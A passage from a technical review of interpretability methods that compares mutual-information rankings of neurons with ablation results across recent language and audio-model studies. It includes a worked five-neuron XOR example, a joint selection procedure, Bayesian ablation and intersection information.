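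Some of the selected neurons may also be false positives. For a word with five sentences per sense, the minimum in this dataset, about 1.3% of uninformative neurons with Gaussian activations would score above 2 by chance, or about 40 neurons in a GPT-2 layer. These would dilute the set and make the selective neurons look less important than they are.

### Grammar and semantic roles

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, selected neurons with a t-test, which compares the difference between two means with its sampling error. They trained models about the size of GPT-2, each on English and one of 15 other languages, and gave each model pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not. In each part of the network, they selected the 5% of units whose activations were most reliably larger on the grammatical sentences.

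Setting these units to zero lowered the models' accuracy at recognising the grammatical sentence by up to 3%, compared with less than 1% for the same number of random units. This is a modest effect for such a large set. One reason may be that the rule selects in only one direction. A neuron that becomes more active when a sentence contains an error would carry just as much information about grammaticality, but this t-test would put it at the bottom of the list.

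Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, studied semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In "The dog took a long walk", the dog is the agent. They trained four small language models. To select neurons, they first found the directions along which a layer's activations varied most and kept those that separated the roles. They then took the neurons with the largest weights in those directions.

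They set the selected neurons' weights to zero, fine-tuned the model to answer questions about roles, and measured the F1 score on questions about the chosen role. Here F1 is the overlap between the predicted and correct answers. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Parameters, excluding embeddings | Agent neurons removed | Time neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | −2.9 | −2.4 |
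| 3.2 million | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| 18.9 million | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| 56.7 million | +14.4 | −4.9 |

Removing the agent neurons made the two smaller models perform worse and the two larger ones perform better. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models have redundant representations of the agent, or ones that interfere with each other. Neurons for location and manner had little or no measurable importance at any model size.

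These results should be treated with caution because each comes from a single fine-tuning run and the scores were low even before the neurons were removed. On questions about agents, the largest model scored 9.6% and the smallest scored 2.9%, so the smallest model's score could fall by at most 2.9 points. On questions about location, the two smallest models scored 0% with or without the selected neurons. However, the researchers report the same trend for agent neurons in versions of GPT-2 and Pythia with up to 410 million parameters, using five runs and random controls.

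The experiment also differs from ordinary ablation because the model trains again after losing the neurons, so other neurons can take over their function. A small effect therefore shows that the model can learn the task without those neurons, but an intact model may still use them.

### Two ways of choosing language neurons

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* shows how much the result of ablation can depend on the rule used to select neurons. It tests LAPE, which uses only how often a neuron fires in each language, against its own rule, which compares the full distributions of activations. Of the 2026 scores, this rule is the closest to mutual information.

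In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons and the distribution-aware rule selected 2,972 that were specific to a single language. The two lists shared 989 neurons, compared with about 30 expected by chance. Replacing the selected activations with averages from other languages raised the prediction loss on Wikipedia text by the following amounts, averaged over seven languages:

| Selected by | Neurons | Increase in the neurons' own language | Increase in other languages |
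|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| Both rules | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Distribution-aware rule only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |

Neurons chosen by both rules were the most selective. Ablating them damaged their own language about 200 times as much as the others. But in SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model, ablating the neurons chosen only by the distribution-aware rule did more than twice as much damage to their own language as ablating the shared ones, although there were also twice as many of them. Agreement between two scores is therefore good evidence that a neuron is specialised, but an analyst who kept only the shared neurons would lose many that matter.

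The researchers also tested whether changing any neuron's activation by a large enough amount would do damage. The selected neurons' activations differ greatly between languages, so replacing them with averages from other languages changes them a lot. For comparison, the researchers took random neurons from outside the selected sets, with the same number in each layer, and shifted each one's activation by as many standard deviations as its selected counterpart's. This raised the loss by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, and it affected all languages equally.

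The interventions also reduced performance on practical tasks. On a multiple-choice reading test, where guessing would give 25%, Llama-3.1-8B scored 47% without intervention. Intervening on the distribution-aware neurons for a language lowered accuracy in that language by an average of 4.9 points and left accuracy in the other languages almost unchanged. With LAPE's neurons, the average drop in the targeted language was 2.8 points.

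Much of the advantage came from neurons that LAPE treats as inactive. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons chosen by the distribution-aware rule had a negative average activation on English text. Intervening on these negative neurons switched the model's output from English to another language in 75% of cases, compared with 15% for the positive English neurons and 1% for LAPE's English neurons. For switching into English, the positive neurons and LAPE's neurons worked better than the negative ones.

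The choice of task variable mattered as well. Very few neurons were specific to Chinese, and intervening on them had almost no effect. However, 232 neurons separated Chinese and Japanese from the other five languages, and intervening on those raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. An analyst who measured only information about whether the text was Chinese might have concluded that the model has few important neurons for Chinese.

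Finally, the result depended on where the researchers recorded the activations. Many recent models multiply the output of the nonlinear function, called the gate, by a second value. Most studies record the gate, but later layers receive only the product. In Llama-3.1-8B, when the researchers selected and changed neurons using the product instead of the gate, the ratio of damage in the neurons' own language to damage in other languages fell from 274 to 97 for the distribution-aware rule, and from 23 to 4 for LAPE. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so firing rates are of little use for identifying the language of a text.

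### Emotion neurons in audio models

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared more selection rules under the same intervention. They studied three models that accept speech and answer in text, and asked them to identify the speaker's emotion. Using recordings that the model had classified correctly, they calculated how often each neuron fired for each emotion. They then selected 0.5% of the neurons by one of four rules:

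- the firing rate for the chosen emotion;
- LAPE, applied to emotions instead of languages;
- the distance between the firing rate for that emotion and the neuron's average rate;
- the gap between the neuron's highest firing rate and its second highest.

Setting the selected neurons to zero changed accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points, averaged over three datasets. The first number is for the emotion used to select the neurons, and the second is for the other emotions:

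| Selection rule | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Firing rate | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| LAPE | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Distance from average | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Gap to second highest | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

The last two rules selected neurons that matter for one emotion and hardly at all for the others. Firing rate selected neurons that were important for every emotion or for none, as expected, since it does not compare classes. LAPE found no useful neurons in two of the models and a moderately selective set in the third, probably because low entropy favours neurons that rarely fire, and removing those changes little.

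The two successful rules resemble mutual information but weigh neurons differently. Suppose two emotions are equally common. One neuron fires on 50% of tokens for the first emotion and 60% for the second, and another fires on 1% and 11%. For both neurons, the two rates are 10 percentage points apart and each is 5 points from their average. But the first neuron carries 0.007 bits about the emotion and the second carries 0.037. Mutual information would therefore rank the second neuron far above the first, and the experiment does not show whether that would be an improvement.

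The random neurons came from the whole network, whereas the selected ones were concentrated in certain layers. Zhao and colleagues report that controls matched by layer gave similar results in preliminary tests. Removing the selected neurons also had little effect on other emotions, which is evidence against a general effect of damaging those layers. The pattern partly held when they selected neurons using one dataset and tested their removal on another, though it was least stable for neutral speech.

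### Ranking by activity and by estimated effect

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between a score based on activity and one based on ablation. Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for neurons specialised in Chinese or English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For their main ranking, they multiplied each activation by the gradient of the loss and averaged the absolute value, which is the attribution-patching estimate of the damage from setting a neuron to zero. For the alternative ranking, they used the difference between a neuron's activations in the two languages.

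For each ranking, they set the top neurons to zero and measured the loss on both languages. They counted the neurons as selective if removing them hurt their own language significantly more than the other:

| Ranking | Selective for Chinese | Selective for English |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 17 of 17 models | 5 of 17 models |
| Difference in activity | 7 of 9 models | 7 of 9 models |

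Chinese neurons look reliable under the first ranking but English ones do not, whereas the two languages look equally specialised under the second. Researchers who each used only one of the rankings could therefore reach different conclusions about the same kind of model.

The ranking based on estimated damage did worse for English because it ranks neurons highly if they matter for English, whether or not they also matter for Chinese. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the English neurons hurt Chinese more than English. Removing the Chinese neurons also hurt Chinese more than English, and by a larger margin, so there was some specialisation, but this model's performance in Chinese was also easier to damage.

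Wu and colleagues corrected for this difference by combining the results for both sets of neurons. After the correction, ablating each set hurt its own language more in all 17 models. They conclude that the models have some localised language structure, but that its form depends on how the analyst defines importance. The evidence is limited because they measured the loss on only 12 sentences per language and tried the second ranking on only nine of the models.

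They also found that selecting the best neuron for a concept exaggerates how well it identifies that concept. In one model, the best neurons for particular concepts, such as Paris, separated them from other text by about 6 standard deviations in the data used for selection, but by only about 2 in new data. Holding such a neuron at a high activation made the model's text worse without introducing the concept, whereas adding a direction that combined many activations did introduce it.

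### The missing overlap figures

No published study appears to report how many neurons rank highly by both mutual information and ablation in a current language model. Gurnee and colleagues ranked neurons by mutual information, but used probe accuracy to compare that ranking with others. Han and colleagues found separate neurons for language and reasoning, but selected them using only attribution patching.

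Two results suggest that the overlap could be small. Kadir and colleagues found that information and ablation mostly gave different rankings, although they ranked components of attention heads, not MLP neurons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports that, in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, magnitude-based lists shared fewer units with attribution-based lists than random lists did. The magnitude-based lists were weighted towards later layers and the attribution-based lists towards early and middle layers, so part of the disagreement may come from pooling units across layers, as it did in image classifiers.

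The successful ablations in this section do not rule out a small overlap between the most informative neurons and the neurons a task depends on. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, of which 100 matter equally for a task and the rest do not matter. If the 100 most informative neurons include 30 of those that matter, removing all 100 would do about three times as much damage as removing 100 random neurons, which would include 10 that matter on average. That ratio is similar to the one Ait Hou and Hwa found in smaller models, yet the 100 most informative neurons would leave out 70 of the 100 that the task depends on.

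## Using both methods together: a worked network and a procedure

Mutual information and ablation can produce opposite rankings of neurons even in a network of five. We can calculate every value exactly in a network this small, so sampling error does not cause the disagreement.

### Five neurons and two tasks

The network receives two bits, A and B, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Neuron n1 copies A, and n2 copies B. Both feed the next layer, where n3, n4 and n5 each compute (A − B)². This is the exclusive-or of the inputs, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

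Task 1 is to report the exclusive-or, and its output is 1 if n3 or n4 is 1. Task 2 is to report A, and its output reads n1 directly. Neuron n5 has no outgoing weight, so it cannot affect either output.

| A (n1) | B (n2) | n3, n4 and n5 | Task 1 output | Task 2 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The intact network is always right on both tasks. The next table gives each neuron's information about the correct answers, and the accuracy that remains after setting that neuron to zero:

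| Neuron | Information, task 1 | Accuracy without it, task 1 | Information, task 2 | Accuracy without it, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0 bits | 50% | 1 bit | 50% |
| n2 | 0 bits | 50% | 0 bits | 100% |
| n3 | 1 bit | 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| n4 | 1 bit | 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| n5 | 1 bit | 100% | 0 bits | 100% |

Without n1, the next layer computes (0 − B)², which equals B. This is the right answer to task 1 only when A is 0. Without n2, it computes A, which is right only when B is 0. If either n3 or n4 is removed, the output still has the other.

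For task 1, mutual information therefore ranks n3, n4 and n5 highest and n1 and n2 lowest, while ablation does the reverse. For task 2, both methods identify only n1.

### Resolving the disagreement

Measuring n1 and n2 together reveals the synergy that their separate values miss: the pair carries the full bit about the exclusive-or.

Ablating n3 and n4 together shows that the network uses them. The output for task 1 is then always 0, which is right half the time, while accuracy on task 2 stays at 100%. Amjad and colleagues cite similar results from a digit classifier, in which removing two neurons often did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Adding n5 to any ablated group changes nothing, so the network does not use n5 even though it is informative.

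An experimenter can reveal the role of n3 without ablating a pair by replacing its value with something other than 0. Zeroing n3 is harmless because an "or" with one input set to 0 outputs its other input, which is already correct. If the experimenter instead gives n3 its value from a random input, n3 is 1 in half of the cases where the answer should be 0, and accuracy on task 1 falls to 75%. Replacing the value of n5 doesn't affect accuracy, whatever the new value is.

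Joint information, like single-neuron information, does not prove that a task uses the neurons. Together, n2 and n3 carry one bit about A, because A is the exclusive-or of the two. But the output for task 2 uses neither neuron, and removing both leaves its accuracy at 100%.

Amjad and colleagues suggest using partial information decomposition for such cases. They would give little importance to neurons that carry only redundant information, and perhaps value synergy more in early layers and unique information more in later ones. This would suit n1 and n2 but undervalue n3 and n4, since task 1 needs at least one of them.

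A neuron can matter this much and carry zero information only when the inputs are balanced. If B is 1 on only 10% of inputs, the exclusive-or usually equals A, and n1 alone carries 0.53 bits about the exclusive-or. Neuron n2 still carries none, and zeroing it now lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points instead of 50. The network is the same in both cases, so an analyst should check whether a surprising result still holds when the proportions of the data change.

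### Whether n2 is specialised

Removing n2 lowers performance on task 1 by 50 points and does not affect task 2, so n2 is as specialised as a neuron can be when measured by ablation. Mutual information shows no specialisation, because n2 on its own carries zero bits about either task's answer.

Both results are correct. Neuron n2 supplies only part of what the network needs to compute the answer to task 1. If the analyst chooses B as the task variable, n2 carries one bit about it and every other neuron carries none. In a real network, the analyst may not know which intermediate variable to test, but a neuron with high ablation damage and no information about the chosen task variable is a good reason to look for one.

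How specialised a neuron looks under ablation also depends on which tasks are compared. If the network had a third task, reporting B, removing n2 would harm two of the three tasks and n2 would look much less specialised. Neuron n1 has the opposite pattern in the original network. It carries information only about the answer to task 2, but removing it harms both tasks equally. Calling n1 "specialised in task 2" without saying in which sense would mislead anyone who planned to remove it.

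### A joint procedure

The following procedure combines the two methods:

1. Choose the target task, its variable Y and several comparison tasks. Split the data into two parts, by document if the inputs are text.
2. On the first part, estimate each neuron's information about Y, correct it for bias, and rank the neurons within each layer. Keep those that pass a permutation test and carry at least some minimum, such as 5% of H(Y).
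3. Add the neurons with the largest effects in single ablations or attribution patching. A list based only on information would omit n1 and n2.
4. Group the redundant neurons. Two informative neurons belong together if each adds almost nothing about Y once the other is known.
5. On the second part of the data, ablate each group, and each neuron that belongs to no group. Measure the damage to the target and comparison tasks, using at least two replacement values.
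6. Repeat step 5 with random groups that have the same number of neurons in each layer.
7. If removing a group does more damage than removing the random groups, restore its members one at a time to see which of them repair it.

In the worked network, step 4 puts n3, n4 and n5 in one group. Removing the group lowers accuracy on task 1 to 50% and leaves task 2 unchanged. Restoring n3 or n4 alone brings task 1 back to 100%, but restoring n5 alone has no effect. Step 7, which restores neurons one at a time, therefore separates n5 from its two copies, n3 and n4. This step can miss neurons that help only in combination, so if no single neuron restores accuracy, the analyst should also restore pairs.

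The results place each neuron in one of four classes for each task:

| Class | Evidence | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | Informative, and damage follows its removal, alone or with its copies | n3, n4 | n1 |
| Encoded only | Informative, but no damage | n5 | None |
| Used only | Damage, but no information on its own | n1, n2 | None |
| Neither | No information and no damage | None | n2, n3, n4, n5 |

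The classes resemble a distinction in neuroscience. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, separate populations of brain cells that supply the sensory information behind a decision (instructive) from those that affect performance without supplying it (permissive). A third group has no causal role but may still contain information inherited from instructive populations, as n5 does. The parallel is imperfect for the "used only" class, because n1 and n2 would look permissive when measured singly, although together they supply everything task 1 needs. A nonlinear probe trained on all the "used only" neurons in a layer can check for such joint information.

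"Neither" is the weakest of the four findings, because a small sample or an insensitive metric can produce it. The class boundaries also depend on thresholds the analyst chose. A table of neurons should therefore list each neuron's class alongside its estimate in bits and the damage on every task.

### Bayesian ablation

Bayesian ablation applies information theory to the ablations themselves. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, describe each ablation by a mask, a list with a 1 for every neuron kept and a 0 for every neuron set to zero. Ordinary ablation asks how accurate the network is with a given mask. Their method reverses the question and asks which masks are likely, given that the network performed the task correctly:

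1. Measure the accuracy, p, on the task with each mask.
2. Give each mask a weight of p/(1 − p), and divide by the total so that the weights become probabilities. The odds separate good masks from bad ones more sharply than accuracy does. A mask with 95% accuracy gets 19 times the weight of one with 50%, instead of about twice.
3. For each neuron, add up the probabilities of the masks that keep it.
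4. Compute the neuron's importance as 1 minus the entropy of "kept or removed", in bits.

A neuron that is necessary for the task is almost always kept, so its entropy is near zero and its importance is near 1. A neuron that interferes with the task is almost always removed, so its importance is also near 1. A neuron that makes no difference is kept half the time, so its importance is zero.

The five-neuron network has 32 masks. The six that keep n1, n2 and at least one of n3 and n4, with or without n5, give perfect accuracy on task 1. Perfect accuracy means infinite odds, so only these six count.

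| Neuron | Probability of being kept, task 1 | Importance, task 1 | Importance, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| n3, n4 | 0.67 each | 0.08 each | 0 |
| n5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The method distinguishes n3 and n4 from n5, which single ablation does not do. Each copy still has low importance because the other can replace it.

With several tasks, the same probabilities give the mutual information between the task and the mask, which measures specialisation in bits. If the two tasks here are equally likely, knowing whether n2 is kept gives 0.31 bits about which task the network performed correctly. The value is 0.02 bits for each of n3 and n4, and zero for n1, which both tasks need, and n5, which neither needs. The whole mask gives 0.42 bits. These values reflect which neurons each task needs. They do not show that n5 encodes the exclusive-or, so Bayesian ablation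 complements mutual information computed from activations but cannot replace it.

Nam and colleagues tested the method on one small network, which predicts 2,896 features of 350 animals. They treated each of the 36 classes of features as a task and masked the 24 units that represent it. On average, the whole mask removed 82.6% of the uncertainty about the task, while a single unit typically removed about 4.2%. They conclude that the network represents tasks by combinations of units. The difference between these figures does not require much synergy, however, since 24 contributions of 4.2% would add up to about 100%. Dependencies between units lowered the entropy of the masks by only 4.6%, which also suggests that the units act fairly independently.

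The main obstacle is the number of masks, which doubles with each added neuron and reaches 16.8 million for 24 neurons. Nam and colleagues suggest sampling masks or training a generative model of them, but they expect that models with billions of parameters may remain difficult to analyse.

A related method, *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025), avoids listing masks. It multiplies the output of each attention head by a learned gate between 0 and 1, and trains only the gates to improve the model's predictions. It fits the gates twice, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0. Gates on heads that help the task stay near 1 both times, gates on heads that interfere stay near 0, and gates on irrelevant heads move towards 1 in one fit and 0 in the other. Fitting takes minutes, even for a model with billions of parameters.

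They tested it on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, fitting the gates from ten random starting points. On a set of syntax tasks, about 70% of heads helped in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% helped in all ten. Redundancy can produce this pattern. In the five-neuron network, pushing the gates towards 0 would leave either n3 or n4 open, depending on the starting point. An analyst who ran the method once would call the other copy irrelevant. On mathematical problems, which may need more of the network, 18% to 38% of heads helped in every run.

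### Intersection information

A neuron in the "encoded and used" class has passed both tests, but the network may not use the particular information the analyst measured. Suppose two neurons have identical, informative activations, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The signals cancel, so the intact network uses neither. Removing one neuron leaves the other's signal uncancelled, which may reduce performance on the task and make both neurons look used. Group ablation would catch this case, because removing both neurons does no harm. Panzeri and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in the brain, where the sum of two cells' spike times identifies the stimulus but the animal's choice depends on the difference.

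Intersection information measures only the part of a response's information about the stimulus that also informs the choice. In an artificial network, the stimulus S could be the correct label, the response R a neuron's activation, and the choice C the network's answer. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, define it as the smaller of two redundancies:

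II = min{ SI(C: S and R), SI(S: R and C) }

The first term is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the response share. It is the largest value of I(S;R) − I(S;R|C) over all joint distributions that have the same stimulus-choice and response-choice distributions as the data. The second term swaps the roles of stimulus and choice.

Taking the minimum prevents a false positive. If S and R are independent fair bits and C is 1 only when both are 1, the first term is 0.31 bits, although R carries no information about S. The second term is zero, so the minimum is zero. Intersection information cannot exceed the information between any two of the three variables, and adding neurons to a group cannot lower the group's true intersection information.

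The method requires the stimulus, response and choice from the same trial, and the network must make mistakes on some trials. If the network is always right, S and C are identical, and intersection information equals ordinary mutual information. In the five-neuron network, it would therefore be one bit about task 1 for n5 and zero for n1 and n2, which repeats the errors of the ranking by information.

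Mistakes help to distinguish the neurons a task uses from those it does not, but only partly. Suppose that task 1 reads only n3, and that n3 and n5 each give the wrong value on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Both carry 0.53 bits about the correct answer. The intersection information is 0.53 bits for n3, whose mistakes are the network's mistakes, and 0.32 bits for n5. The unused neuron scores lower, but well above zero, because both neurons follow the same stimulus. If n5 also made the same mistakes as n3, the two scores would be equal. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a response that causes the choice from one that merely correlates with the cause. Panzeri and colleagues argue that only intervention can do so, because setting a neuron to a value chosen by the experimenter breaks its link with whatever it copies.

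Pica and colleagues first tested intersection information on a simulated decision with 100 trials per session. It fell as they added noise to the response or the choice, and rose as the choice depended more on the recorded response. They then analysed 299 cells from rats that distinguished textures with their whiskers and were right 76.9% of the time. Mutual information with the texture was similar for spike timing and spike rate, at 0.009 and 0.0085 bits, so it would not have revealed a difference between them on its own. Intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing and 0.003 bits for rate, which suggests that the rats relied more on timing.

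Large groups of neurons need a further approximation. *MINT* (2025), which presents a software toolbox, recommends calculating information directly for at most two or three neurons. For larger groups, a classifier first predicts the stimulus from the activity, and its prediction replaces the response in the calculation. This loses some information, but it allowed Lorenz, Engel and colleagues to study groups of up to 19 cells in the auditory cortex of mice. Extrapolating from those groups, they estimated that about 23 cells would carry enough information about a tone to account for the animals' accuracy. The estimate rose to about 34 when they counted only information that also informed the animals' choice.

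*Granger sensori-behavioral functional taxonomy of neuronal ensemble activity* (Khosravi, Francis and colleagues, 2026) labels each cell by whether the stimulus helps predict its activity, whether its activity helps predict behaviour, and whether the two effects involve the same information. The method takes the other recorded cells into account, so it can discount a cell that merely receives its signal from one of them. In mice distinguishing tones, cells that met all three conditions responded differently on correct and incorrect trials throughout the period after the tone. In cells that met only the first two, the differences were brief and mostly came before the tone. These labels still rest on prediction, and the analysis covered ten cells at a time.
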